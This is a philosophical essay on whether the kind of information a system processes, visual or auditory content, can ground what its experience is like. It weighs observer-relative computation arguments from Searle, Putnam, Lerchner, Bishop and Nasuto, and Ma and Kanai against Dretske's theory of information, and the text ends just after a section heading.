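# Can the kind of information a system processes explain what its experience is like?

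## The question, the objection and the reply

Philosophers of mind use the term phenomenal character for what an experience is like for the one who has it. Seeing red, for example, differs in phenomenal character from hearing a tone. *Representational Theories of Consciousness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the examples of the colour in a visual experience and the timbre of a heard sound. Many writers call such qualities qualia. Cognitive scientists describe seeing and hearing as ways of processing information. The question is whether seeing feels the way it does because the information is visual, and whether hearing feels the way it does because the information is auditory.

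A processor that subtracts each number in a list from the next one turns 10, 10, 10, 200, 200, 200 into 0, 0, 190, 0, 0. If the numbers came from a row of pixels in a camera, the 190 marks an edge where a dark patch meets a bright one. If they came from a microphone, it marks a jump in air pressure, perhaps the start of a click. The circuit carries out the same five subtractions on the same voltages either way. The list doesn't even show whether its order is spatial, as with the pixels, or temporal, as with the pressure readings. Someone who had only the processor on a bench, and couldn't see where its cable leads, could not tell whether the 190 is visual or auditory.

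### Vehicles, contents and bits

The 190 is stored in the processor as a pattern of voltages. Philosophers call a physical state that carries content a vehicle, and the content is what the state represents as being the case. Here, one vehicle has two candidate contents: that brightness rises between the third pixel and the fourth, or that pressure rises between the third reading and the fourth.

Engineers often mean something else by information. Shannon information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose a sensor reading takes any of 256 values with equal probability, and the processor's memory copies it without error. The uncertainty about the reading is log₂ 256 = 8 bits, and none remains once the memory's contents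 are known, so the memory carries 8 bits about the reading. The figure is the same whether the sensor measures brightness or pressure, because Shannon information leaves out meaning. Anyone who explains the difference between sight and hearing by the kind of information involved must therefore mean more than a number of bits, and probably means content.

Most of the dispute has centered on computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for a mind, whatever the system is made of. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, trace it to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who modelled the mind on the digital computer in the 1960s and had publicly abandoned the view by 1988, though others kept it. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which the most popular account of consciousness was functionalism,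 the broader doctrine that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system.

### The objection

Critics of computational functionalism argue that processing information cannot by itself give a system experience with a particular character. They say that manipulating symbols is the same sort of activity whatever the symbols stand for, so symbol manipulation alone cannot explain why seeing deep blue feels different from hearing middle C.

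The objector answers that what an experience is like comes from what the symbols stand for. Chalmers (1995) provided the material for this answer in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, when he asked why visual and auditory information-processing should come with visual or auditory experience. He presented this as a puzzle about why there is any experience at all. But his question pairs visual processing with visual experience and auditory processing with auditory experience, which looks like a clue to a narrower puzzle about why an experience is of one kind rather than another. Rapaport (2022), in *A Role for Qualia*, separates the question of why people experience anything from the question of why the firing of certain neurons gives someone the sight of a friend and not the sound of middle C.

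In its strongest form, the objection addresses only the puzzle about sight and sound. The objector need not believe that the little processor sees or hears anything, or that information is enough to produce experience. The objector claims only that if a system has experience, the kind of information it processes makes that experience visual or auditory. This claim has explanatory appeal because neurons in the visual and auditory parts of the brain signal in much the same way, by brief electrical pulses, so differences in the pulses themselves seem unlikely to explain the difference between seeing blue and hearing middle C. What the pulses are about does differ, in a way that matches the difference in experience. The same idea extends to differences within a single sense, since a state about something red and a state about something green also differ in content. Representationalism develops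 this idea into a theory, which holds that content, either alone or together with the way a system represents it, fixes phenomenal character.

### The reply

Defenders of the original criticism answer by asking what makes a state visual or auditory to begin with. Their reply has four premises.

1. What happens inside a system does not settle whether its content is visual or auditory.
2. An external mapping settles it, that is, an assignment of the system's states to things or values outside the system.
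3. That mapping depends on an observer.
4. Phenomenal character is intrinsic: a subject has it regardless of what exists or happens outside the subject.

Therefore content cannot ground phenomenal character, where to ground it is to be what makes it the way it is.

The conclusion can be shown with two systems that are exactly alike and that, for the sake of argument, both have experiences. One is connected to a camera and the other to a microphone, but the same numbers arrive at both. By premises 1 and 2, one system has visual content and the other has auditory content. If the objector is right, one sees and the other hears. But the systems are internally identical, and by premise 4 nothing else bears on phenomenal character, so what the experience is like must be the same for both. The objector's view therefore contradicts premise 4.

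An opponent might object that the eye is part of the person, whereas the camera was not part of the processor. This has some force, because if the boundary includes the sensors, the two systems are no longer alike inside. One contains a light detector and the other a diaphragm, so an engineer who opened the casing could tell them apart, and premise 1 would fail. Percy argues that no boundary around a system that carries out an algorithm is physically privileged. He gives the example of a laptop whose screen a robot reads to finish the calculation aloud. For the blind user who typed in the question, the relevant system is the laptop and the robot together. But if boundaries are that flexible, a defender of the reply cannot simply assume one that excludes the sense organs, and has to argue that experience depends on the brain, or some part of it, and that the eye matters only for what it delivers.

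### Where the premises come from

The four premises come from several writers, most of whom were discussing computation in general rather than sight and hearing. For premise 1, Percy gives the example of a machine that outputs 1, 0, 0. This output can stand for 100 apples, 4 permutations or a quarter, depending on the number base and units someone chooses, and nothing in the machine's inner workings supports one reading over the others. Relabelling arguments take this point much further by renaming a system's states while leaving its physical behaviour unchanged.

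Premise 2 comes from a dispute about robots. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters and so produces sensible answers in a language he does not understand. Some critics suggested putting the room inside a robot with a camera, so that the symbols would have causal links to the world. In the account that Bishop and Nasuto endorse, Searle replied that the camera only feeds in more symbols. Bishop and Nasuto add that such a robot works in three stages. First, a sensor turns light or pressure into a continuous voltage, which a converter turns into digital states. Second, the program operates on those states. Third, motors turn the result into movement. The subtraction in the example happens entirely in the second stage, and the camera and the microphone differ only in the first.

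This reply shows less than its defenders sometimes conclude from it. Searle's point was about what the man understands. The processor may well be unable to appreciate that its numbers come from light, but the numbers may still carry information about light. A defender of the reply can answer that content the system can't make sense of is unlikely to explain what the system's experience is like. That is reasonable, but it is an additional claim about which contents could matter to a subject, and it does not establish that the content is missing.

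The best-known recent statement of premise 3 is *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) by Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. He argues that symbolic computation is a "mapmaker-dependent description", because an experiencing agent has to divide continuous physical processes into a finite set of meaningful states before there are any symbols to compute with. According to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026), readers downloaded the paper 28,304 times within six weeks, and Lerchner states that its findings do not reflect his employer's views.

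An earlier paper, *Abstract Platforms of Computation* (Spencer, Roesch and colleagues, 2013, with Bishop and Nasuto among the co-authors), had already distinguished the intrinsic dynamics of a physical system from the computation that an external agent finds meaningful in it. Bishop and Nasuto illustrate the distinction with a chess program. Someone could use the same program to control a strip of coloured lamps in an art installation, with each square of the board assigned to a lamp and the value of the piece on it setting the colour. They conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from the human practices around it. This is plausible for chess programs, but it less obviously applies to an animal's visual system, which no one designed and no one puts to use.

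*Grounded Computation & Consciousness* (2024) gives a more abstract argument for premise 3. It argues that a computation takes abstract inputs, so something must first turn the concrete system into an abstract representation. That step cannot itself be only a computation, or it too would need an abstract input. The step therefore requires an interpreting system, an observer. The paper allows that an interpreter can interpret itself, so the observer might be the subject whose experience is in question. Percy thinks this move is available to someone explaining cognition, who can take the brain's first-person perspective for granted as the source of meaning, but not to someone explaining phenomenal consciousness, because that perspective is then what needs explaining, and a regress begins.

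Percy also gives the most direct reason for thinking that experience does not depend on how observers see it. If it did, one person could change whether another was actually conscious just by taking a different view of them. Hardly anyone will accept that, but the argument may not support premise 4.

### Mass, weight and money

An astronaut with a mass of 70 kilograms has that mass on Earth, on the Moon and in empty space. In classical physics, mass is an intrinsic property, one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. Her weight is extrinsic because it depends on her surroundings, and it is about 690 newtons on Earth and about 113 on the Moon. But weight does not depend on what anyone thinks, and a rock on a world that no one has ever seen still has a weight. The banknote in her pocket is money only because people treat it as money, so being money is an observer-relative property.

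The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic properties is different from the distinction between observer-independent and observer-relative ones. Weight, for example, is extrinsic but observer-independent. Showing that a property depends on something outside the thing that has it therefore does not show that the property depends on an observer.

Writers often move from one distinction to the other without saying so. Lerchner denies that symbolic computation is an intrinsic physical process and concludes that it is a description that depends on a mapmaker, as though those were the only options. Bishop and Nasuto similarly contrast observer-dependent computation with intrinsic consciousness. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, come closest to keeping the two distinctions separate. They distinguish dependence on an interpreter's stipulation from dependence on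 causal relations to the environment, and hold that arguments about mapmakers apply only to stipulation. In their example, a coin has the role of heads or tails in a bet only because someone gives it that role, whereas a heart generates pressure and moves fluid whatever anyone calls it.

A camera involves both kinds of fact. That 200 means "bright" is like money, because it depends on people reading the number that way. That the numbers go up when more light reaches the sensor is like weight, because it involves something outside the processor and continues whether or not anyone interprets the numbers. Bishop and Nasuto would point out that an external mapmaker calibrated the converter. That is true of cameras, but something a person set up can continue without depending on anyone's interpretation.

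With these distinctions drawn, the reply splits into two arguments. The first says that content is observer-relative and phenomenal character is not, so content cannot ground phenomenal character. This argument needs premise 3, but only a much weaker version of premise 4, that experience does not depend on how anyone interprets the subject. Percy's consideration supports that version. The second argument reaches the same conclusion by saying that content depends on something outside the subject, while phenomenal character does not. It does not need premise 3, which the case of the two identical systems never used, but it needs premise 4 at full strength. Support for the weak version of premise 4 does not justify relying on the strong one, because something can be independent of interpretation and still depend on things outside the subject, as the astronaut's weight depends on the planet.

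Even if one of these arguments succeeds, it is unclear how much it weakens computational functionalism. Percy finds that the vulnerable theories are those that need states to be about something, including some on which a state becomes conscious when another state labels it an accurate representation of reality. Other computational theories can appeal to causal structure alone, although Percy thinks they must then specify which inputs and outputs count and where the system ends. Rapaport, a functionalist, illustrates how a theory might do without content. In arithmetic, any objects that stand in the right relations can play the role of the number 3. In the same way, he suggests, some physical implementation plays the role of red in an agent's mind.

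Premises 1 and 2 can be tested against relabelling arguments, the internal structure of information, integrated information theory (which identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects a system has on itself), experiments that reroute the signals of one sense, and networks that handle text, images and sound in a single format. Premise 3 can be tested against accounts of how states acquire their content from causes, history and use. Premise 4 depends on whether a subject's surroundings can affect what an experience is like. Representationalists, who derive the experience from the content, dispute the conclusion itself.

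## Why the same physical states can be read as different information

### Names and groupings

Two engineers might use identical devices, each with four states that occur equally often, to record different things. One records the colour of a lamp and calls the states red, yellow, green and blue. The other records which note an organ is playing and calls them C, D, E and F. The uncertainty about a device's state is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of a state and the sum runs over all the states. With p = ¼, each state contributes ¼ × 2 = ½ bit, so the total is 2 bits for both devices.

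The same holds for any number of states and any probabilities. The formula uses only the states' probabilities, which a one-to-one relabelling doesn't change. The information that one variable carries about another also stays the same, because it depends only on how often each pair of states occurs together. If the device always tracks the lamp, it carries 2 bits about the lamp, and calling the lamp's colours C, D, E and F would not change that.

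Merging states does change the number of bits. Suppose the first engineer can't tell red from green and writes "red" for both. She now has three states with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, and the total falls to 1.5 bits. So the number of bits depends on which physical states someone counts as the same, but not on what they are called. Several well-known arguments about computation don't distinguish naming states from grouping them, and they look weaker once we do.

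### One gate, two functions

Simply relabelling a device's physical states can change which logical function it appears to compute. Bishop and Nasuto show this with an example from Spencer and colleagues, a logic gate with two inputs and one output. The first three columns of the table give the gate's physical behaviour, and the last two show how that behaviour reads when an engineer treats one voltage as TRUE (T) and the other as FALSE (F), or the reverse.

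| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V is TRUE | If 0 V is TRUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | T, T → T | F, F → F |

In the fourth column, the output is TRUE only when both inputs are TRUE, which is the function AND. In the fifth, the output is TRUE when at least one input is TRUE, which is OR. The gate is physically the same in both cases. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that the function a physical system computes always depends partly on the mapping an observer applies to it.

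The example shows that the labels are arbitrary, since nothing in the gate makes 5 volts TRUE. It only partly supports the claim that the computation is arbitrary too. Each of the three wires can be labelled in two ways, so there are 2³ = 8 labellings, which yield eight of the 16 possible functions from two truth values to one, including AND and OR. None yields exclusive-or, which is TRUE when exactly one input is TRUE. Exclusive-or gives each output for two of the four input combinations, while this gate gives one output for three of them and the other output for the fourth, and relabelling can't change that split. Bishop and Nasuto accept that fewer consistent functions fit a system as it grows more complex, but they hold that some dependence on labels always remains.

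One could therefore describe the gate without truth values, by saying that its output is high only when both inputs are high. AND and OR are then two names for that one pattern. Whether they are also two different computations depends on whether a computation is a function on truth values or a pattern in what the device does, and the table doesn't show which it is. The reply to the objection about sight and sound works either way, because it relies only on the first claim, that a system's physical states don't determine how they should be labeled.

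### Symbols, automata and rocks

In his Chinese room argument, Searle granted that the man manipulates symbols but denied that he understands them. By 1992, as Ma and Kanai summarise him, he also denied that syntax (symbols and the rules for combining them, apart from any meaning) is intrinsic to physics, because the same physical states can be given incompatible syntactic readings. On this later view, a voltage becomes a symbol, even a meaningless one, only when someone treats it as one.

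Bishop and Nasuto side with Searle, but they borrow a distinction from the philosopher Ernst Cassirer that fits badly with Searle's later view. A signal, such as 5 volts in a circuit, produces a definite response in a suitable system, while a symbol has a meaning. Signals, they write, remain purely physical even when combined by AND, OR and NOT. If that is right, some syntax is physical, and only the meaning has to come from elsewhere. This position is more modest than Searle's and probably better.

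Putnam made a more ambitious argument in 1988, claiming that every ordinary open physical system realises every finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and rules for passing between them. For example, an automaton might run through the states A, B, A, B, while a rock warming in the sun passes through four different physical states in four seconds. If we label the rock's state A in the first and third seconds and B in the second and fourth, the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B. If the automaton had run A, A, B, A instead, a different labelling of the same four states would have matched it just as well. Putnam concluded that having a certain functional organisation would then amount to no more than behaving as if one had it, so functionalism would reduce to behaviourism, the doctrine that to have a mind is to be disposed to behave in certain ways.

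Bishop turned this into a reductio (an argument that refutes a view by drawing an absurd conclusion from it), which he called "Dancing with Pixies". If carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, and any physical system carries out any computation over a finite stretch of time under some mapping, then rocks, clouds, rivers and the economy all have experiences. Bishop and Nasuto add that if a theory gives us no way to tell conscious systems from rocks, it has failed to explain consciousness.

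Anyone defending computational functionalism has to reject the second premise, and the philosopher David Chalmers gave a reason to do so. The mapping for the rock covers only what the rock actually did. An automaton also has rules for inputs it never received and states it never entered, and Chalmers required a system to match those as well. The little processor that turned 10, 10, 10, 200, 200, 200 into 0, 0, 190, 0, 0 meets this requirement. If the fourth number had been 50, it would have stored 0, 0, 40, 150, 0. The mapping of the rock's four states doesn't specify what the rock would have done with a 50. Ma and Kanai similarly say that a single trajectory doesn't determine which computation is being performed, and that a computing mechanism is an organised space of possible trajectories.

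Bishop's side can reply that if two systems go through the same physical states for a minute, it seems odd that only one of them should have an experience, merely because they would have responded differently to another input. This is odd, but it may be a weak objection. What a circuit would have done depends on how its parts are connected now, just as a glass that never falls is fragile because of how its molecules hold together now. The rock and the processor differ in their actual construction during that minute, so a functionalist need not say that a mere possibility makes the difference.

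The counterfactual requirement therefore rules out reading automata into rocks, at least in this simple way. But it doesn't settle whether the gate computes AND or OR, because all four rows of the gate's table already describe what would happen under each pair of inputs, and both functions fit all four rows equally well. Nor does it settle whether the 190 marks an edge in an image or a jump in air pressure, since the processor would respond to every possible list in the same way on either reading. The requirement takes away much of the freedom to group unlike states together, which Putnam's argument relies on, but it doesn't limit how we name those states.

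### The mapmaker

Lerchner starts from the standard definition of implementing a computation. A mapping f takes each physical state p to an abstract state A. The system implements the computation if, whenever physics takes it from p to p′, the rules of the computation lead from f(p) to f(p′). For the gate, f takes 5 volts to TRUE. The physical states are in the machine, but Lerchner argues that the abstract states are concepts, which exist only in somebody who has them. He argues that the mapping isn't in the machine either, because it is that person's assignment of physical states to concepts. He calls this person the "mapmaker" rather than the "observer" because the person has to do something, not just look on.

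Lerchner calls what the mapmaker does "alphabetization" and distinguishes it from discretization, which needs no mapmaker. Discretization happens when a physical system settles into a stable state, as when a transistor settles at 5 volts and resists small disturbances. Alphabetization is the further step of assigning stable states to a fixed set of symbols, so that a range of slightly different voltages counts as the same "1". A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts has real physical effects, but it does not count as a change in the computation if both voltages fall under one symbol. Lerchner applies the same reasoning to Shannon information, which requires a finite set of symbols and a probability for each, because light and membrane voltages do not arrive sorted into such a set.

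Lerchner's main illustration is a device that steps through a sequence of stable voltages. Under one key the sequence is Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, and under another it is market data. It could also be a melody running backwards, or noise if someone divided the voltages into finer or coarser symbols. Lerchner finds nothing in the voltages that favours any of these readings, and he infers that the computation isn't in the device.

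However, Lerchner's list mixes readings that keep the trace's pattern and change its subject matter with readings that lose the pattern. The symphony opens with three Gs and an E flat. Suppose the device holds 3 volts for three steps and then 1 volt for one. With a key in which 3 volts means G and 1 volt means E flat, the trace gives the opening. With a key in which 3 volts means 100 dollars and 1 volt means 96 dollars, it gives a share price that stays level and then drops. The share price alone is enough to show that the trace isn't intrinsically about music. But no consistent key turns the trace into the tune backwards, which begins with one note and continues with three of another. That would require reading the trace from its end or letting the same voltage stand for different notes at different times. Nor can a consistent key turn it into a price that rises at every step. The reading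 as noise groups the voltages differently rather than renaming them.

Lerchner draws a second contrast, between two kinds of causation, that bears more directly on experience. A logic gate, he points out, switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because something hurts, and it would switch just the same if its symbols referred to nothing. He calls causation by physical properties vehicle causality and causation by meaning content causality, and he holds that a digital machine has only vehicle causality. This gives the reply to the objector some extra support. Whether the 190 is about brightness or pressure makes no difference to anything the processor does next, so it would be surprising if it determined what an experience was like.

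A fact can lack causal power and still not depend on an observer. A hollow in wet sand is a footprint because a foot made it, not because anyone interprets it as one. A hollow of the same shape made with a spade would hold just as much water, so the footprint's origin plays no part in holding it. It is also hard to see how the argument could apply only to machines. A neuron fires because of the voltage across its membrane, and it would fire the same way if a surgeon's electrode had produced that voltage instead of a red surface. Lerchner answers that experience in a living body is a physical condition with causal power of its own. That may be so, but it restores causal power to the experience, not to what the neuron's activity is about. If a lack of causal power disqualifies content, it does so in brains too, so the argument works better as a reply to the objector than as a contrast between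 brains and computers.

Lerchner's boldest claim is that the mapmaker must already be an experiencing agent, so computation comes after consciousness and can't produce it. He argues that people form the concept of red by finding what many experiences of redness have in common. An algorithm that sorts data into clusters finds only what he calls a compressed address, because no experience of red anchors the cluster. But computational functionalists, who think the right computation produces experience, also think it could produce a mapmaker, and they will ask why a cluster that plays the right role in a system isn't a concept. The claim that only experience could make it one is close to the conclusion Lerchner is trying to support.

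The essay *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* makes a similar case more briefly. It argues that computation is fuzzy and belongs to our map of a system, while whether a system has an experience, and what kind, is an objective fact, so experience can't be computation. This inference is sound if everything about a computation belongs to the map, but it rules out less if only the labels do.

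### Who or what decides the grouping

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's account of computation is meant to work without anyone choosing how to map physical states to computational ones. As Ma and Kanai present it, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate states according to rules that are sensitive to differences between those states. The states can be made of anything and need not mean anything. On this account, the names "0" and "1" are arbitrary, but which voltages count as the same digit is not, because the mechanism responds to some differences between voltages and not to others.

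A circuit that joins two inputs through equal resistors to a single output produces the average of the input voltages. With inputs of 0 or 5 volts, the output is 0, 2.5 or 5 volts. The circuit computes AND for someone who counts any voltage above 4 volts as TRUE, and OR for someone who sets the threshold at 1 volt. Both people treat high voltage as TRUE and disagree only about which voltages to group together, and nothing in the resistors favours either grouping. Connecting the output to a transistor that switches on at 4 volts settles the grouping, because the transistor responds the same way to 0 and 2.5 volts and differently to 5, whether or not anyone is observing it.

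Lerchner objects that this only hides the mapmaker. He accepts that the stable states exist but argues that someone must still decide to group them into a particular alphabet. His objection is reasonable for the bare resistors but much less convincing for the resistors and transistor together, because the transistor responds the same way to 0 and 2.5 volts. A critic could reply that someone chose to include the transistor in the system, but where the system ends is a separate question from how its states are grouped into an alphabet.

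Bishop and Nasuto also argue against mechanistic accounts more broadly. They consider a rule proposed by the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver, by which a computational model explains something only if its parts correspond to the parts and causal relations of a real mechanism. They reply that this rule ensures the model describes the mechanism accurately, but the model is still only a description. They also consider Marcin Miłkowski's appeal to evolution, which holds that no engineer or interpreter is necessary because natural selection gave an animal's nervous system its functions. They answer that selection favours mechanisms that help an animal survive, but does not choose among different ways of dividing those mechanisms into states, inputs and outputs. They support this with the AND/OR gate, but the gate shows only that the same mechanism can be given different names. An animal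 that flees when two of its detectors are active together will survive equally well whether a biologist says the neuron that combines them computes AND or OR. Selection preserved the tendency to flee on that pattern, and both descriptions agree about the pattern.

### Three kinds of choice

Ma and Kanai sort the choices that go into saying what a system computes into three tiers. The first is the choice of labels, such as whether to read the same voltage trace as Beethoven or as a share price. They fully accept the critics' argument that any theory which locates experience at this tier fails. The second tier, the partition, is the choice of where the system ends, which variables describe it, and which interventions on those variables to consider. A neuroscientist makes these choices when deciding to study one brain area in terms of firing rates and to disturb it with pulses of light. The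 third tier is the grain, or how finely to distinguish states within the partition, and they argue that the system's own dynamics can determine it.

They separate the tiers because a partition or a grain can be wrong about the system, while a label can't. Calling 5 volts FALSE yields the same predictions as calling it TRUE. But someone who claims that the transistor above switches at 1 volt predicts that an output of 2.5 volts will turn it on, and it won't. Lerchner would say that deciding which interventions to consider already fixes an alphabet. Ma and Kanai reply that experiments can refute this choice, and that the objection treats it as if they couldn't.

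Effective information, a measure from the work of Erik Hoel, is one suggested way for a system's dynamics to pick out a grain, or level of detail, at which to describe it. To calculate it, one sets the system to each of its states equally often and works out how much knowing the chosen state reduces uncertainty about the next one. For example, suppose a device has four states. From each of the first three, it jumps to one of those three with equal probability, and the fourth always leads back to itself. The device's effective information is 2 − ¾ log₂ 3, or about 0.81 bits. If one groups the first three states together, the device has two states, each of which always leads back to itself, and its effective information is 1 bit. The coarser description has more effective information whether its two states are called red and green or C and D.

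The result also depends on a convention about how often each state is set. The second calculation sets each of the two coarse states half the time, so it sets the original fourth state half the time instead of a quarter. With the original frequencies, the coarse description also comes out at 0.81 bits and has no advantage. So the device's behaviour determines which grain scores highest only after someone has chosen the measure. Ma and Kanai accept a dependence of this general kind. They say that the choice of criterion depends on what one takes consciousness to be, that experiments can discriminate between the resulting theories, and that they have no principle by which a system would select its own partition. Their claim is therefore weaker than the label "intrinsic" suggests, but it still means that the grain is not up to the observer, given a criterion and a partition that experiments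 support.

They turn the separation into two requirements on any computational property that might matter to consciousness. The first, which they call C1, is that the property can be specified without an observer's labels. Fixing how the system would respond to every intervention must also fix whether it has the property, no matter how anyone renames its variables, just as a triangle keeps its angles when someone swaps the x and y axes. The second, C2, is that the property depends on variables that constrain one another, in a way that shows up when someone intervenes on them.

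Ma and Kanai test these two requirements on a small Hopfield network, a set of simple units whose connections pull it towards certain stable patterns. Renaming all the units, and the connections to match, doesn't change which patterns are stable. The network corrects a small push to a single unit, but a large enough push moves it to another pattern. It meets both requirements. A lookup table with the same outputs fails the second, because it stores answers and has no units that pull on one another. A recording of the network's activity also fails the second, because altering one moment of it doesn't alter what comes next. A bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms, meets the first requirement and responds reliably to intervention, but it has effectively only one variable, which therefore has nothing to constrain. Nobody, including Ma and Kanai, thinks that meeting the requirements makes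 the Hopfield network conscious. They are necessary conditions, and what else is needed has to come from particular theories.

### Types, mechanisms and metabolism

Bishop and Nasuto respond to a version of this position that Kanai set out in an unfinished manuscript and an online summary, so they do not address the three tiers. They grant that voltages constrain other voltages without anyone's help. But they argue that "the right causal organisation" describes a type that many different systems could share. A type is abstract even when each system that belongs to it is concrete, and someone has to determine which systems belong. On their view, the mapmaker is still needed, now to pick out causal structures rather than to assign meanings.

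This argument proves too much. Having a mass of 70 kilograms is also a type, and many objects share it, but a person can have that mass even if no one sorts objects by mass. People choose the concept, but her mass determines whether it applies to her. The argument would also count against Bishop and Nasuto's own theory, which ties consciousness to a metabolism that produces and maintains the organism's parts. Bacteria, oaks and people share that kind of organisation, so it is a type as well. Bishop and Nasuto say they identify only each instance of consciousness with a particular physical process, not consciousness in general with a type of process. But they still need a way to tell which processes are relevant, and any general answer will mention a type.

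The second half of their answer is more serious. Two systems could have the same causal organisation but differ in what they are made of and in whether they keep themselves alive. If experience requires a living body with something at stake, the organisation alone won't be enough. They think the causal organisation of a thermostat overlaps a good deal with that of a neuron, though not in a way that makes either conscious. This example is weak against Ma and Kanai, because many thermostats work by means of a bimetallic strip, which Ma and Kanai use as a test case and which fails their second requirement. But causal organisation might still not be enough for experience, and Ma and Kanai leave open whether consciousness depends on biochemistry. This possibility has no bearing on observers, though, because the claim that metabolism matters would be true or false even if every fact about computation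 were as independent of observers as mass is.

So Bishop and Nasuto do not show that computation as such is arbitrary. The best evidence for their side comes from the choice of boundary and criterion. Ma and Kanai concede that theory plays a role in that choice, and the case of the resistors without a transistor suggests that there may sometimes be no single right answer.

### Whether "visual" is only a label

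Ma and Kanai set out to defend computational accounts of consciousness, but their first requirement supports much of the reply to the objector. If the system is the processor alone, a full description of what it would do with every possible list of numbers still doesn't settle whether a given 190 is an edge in an image or a jump in pressure. The property of storing an edge in an image therefore fails the requirement, and so does the property of being auditory. A functionalist who appeals only to causal structure can accept this without giving anything up. It is a bigger problem for the objector, who wanted the subject matter to make the difference.

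This supports premise 1, that what happens inside a system does not settle whether its content is visual or auditory, but only for systems as simple as the processor. The relabelling works there because exactly the same operations serve for both subject matters, and it may not work in other systems. Suppose that the colour device can move only around the cycle red, yellow, green, blue and back to red, in either direction, while the note device can move only up and down the row C, D, E, F. All four states may still occur equally often in each, so that both devices carry 2 bits. But the colours form a ring with four links and the notes a line with three. No one-to-one renaming turns the first device into the second, and an engineer who had only the devices could tell them apart. She could conclude that their subject matters were not the same one under different names, though not that the ring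 stood for colours. To apply premise 1 to brains, a defender has to show either that seeing and hearing have the same structure, or that a difference in structure would still not make one of them visual.

Relabelling gives less support to premise 2. Premise 2 is that an external mapping settles the content, but the examples show only that, in simple cases, nothing internal does. Such systems might have no visual or auditory content at all, which is roughly how Searle and Lerchner regard a machine without a user. Premise 2 therefore needs a further reason to think that something outside the system settles the content. The obvious candidate is the cable that leads to the camera. But that connection is physical, and an engineer can't change it by renaming the processor's states. So even if the cable settles what the 190 is about, it doesn't yet follow that an observer does.

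## Whether content fixed from outside depends on an observer

Suppose someone secretly swaps the processor's camera for a microphone overnight. In the morning the engineer reads a 190 and notes that an edge has come into view. She is wrong, because the number now comes from a jump in air pressure, and everyone else in the building could make the same mistake. Money is different. One person can mistake a withdrawn banknote for a valid one, but everyone can't be wrong together, because a note that everyone treats as money is money. This difference is a reason to doubt premise 3, that the mapping which settles a state's content depends on an observer. It doesn't refute the premise, because it assumes that the 190 is about whatever is at the other end of the cable, and that assumption needs a theory to support it.

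### Information without an interpreter

The philosopher Fred Dretske offered a theory of information that leaves interpreters out. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, complains that many cognitive scientists treat information as something minds impose on meaningless events. He thinks this gets things backwards, because the ability to interpret is one of the things a theory of mind has to explain. His own definition uses only probabilities. A signal r carries the information that a source s has the property F when

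P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the source. In other words, F is certain given the signal and uncertain without it.

Suppose an edge falls between the third and fourth pixels in 2 percent of the camera's pictures. If the equipment works, a 190 third in the processor's list raises the probability of an edge there from 0.02 to 1, so the 190 carries the information that there is an edge. After the swap, the same 190 carries the information that the pressure has jumped.

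Dretske applies the definition to the eye. The discharge of a photoreceptor carries the information that a photon has arrived. A pattern of firing in a cluster of ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, carries the information that the light changes sharply along a line. We can also apply it to the cochlea, the coiled organ of the inner ear. Different places along the cochlea vibrate most strongly at different frequencies, so firing in the fibres from one place can carry the information that there is a vibration near 262 hertz (middle C). Similar pulses therefore depend on light in the optic nerve and on vibration in the auditory nerve.

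That dependence has to be lawful. A thermometer carries no information about the room next door, even if both rooms happen to be at 72 degrees, because it would still read 72 if the room next door were hotter or colder.

Although k refers to what somebody knows, it need not make content depend on an observer. In Dretske's example, a chess player who learns that a knight is not on one square can tell where it is only if she already knows that other pieces occupy the remaining squares it could have reached. She got that knowledge from earlier signals, and Dretske applies the definition to those signals in turn. For a ganglion cell, we can leave k out.

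Dretske makes a more serious concession when he says that the probability is 1 only if we hold some things fixed, such as the state of the wiring. He calls these channel conditions and admits that there is something arbitrary or pragmatic about what counts as one. He compares this to calling a refrigerator empty, which is true only if we ignore the dust and the air molecules. The comparison seems to favour him, because whether the refrigerator contains milk doesn't depend on our standard of emptiness.

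Suppes, in *Probability and information*, objects to requiring a probability of 1. He argues that no real particle counter catches every particle, and that it would be absurd to conclude that such counters convey no information. Dretske's main reason for the requirement is that a lower threshold would allow information to be lost along a chain of links. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, two links that were each 91 percent reliable would both count as passing a message on, but if their errors were independent, the message would get through both intact only about 83 percent of the time. Suppes answers that information does decay in this way, and that we should expect it to. He is probably right, but his correction doesn't help premise 3, because neither whether a counter misses particles nor how often it does so depends on an observer.

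The definition has a different problem, which is that it attributes too much information to a state. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Dretske calls this the xerox principle. When someone watches a distant cannon fire, her retina carries the information that there was a flash. Since the explosion that makes the flash also makes a bang, her retina carries the information that there was a bang as well. A few seconds later, her cochlea carries both pieces of information too. So carrying information about light and none about sound can't be what makes the retina's state visual. We could call it visual because it depends on the cannon only through light, so closing her eyes would break the connection. That is a physical fact, like the cable, but it concerns how the information arrives, while the objector relied on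 what the information is about.

### Functions and natural selection

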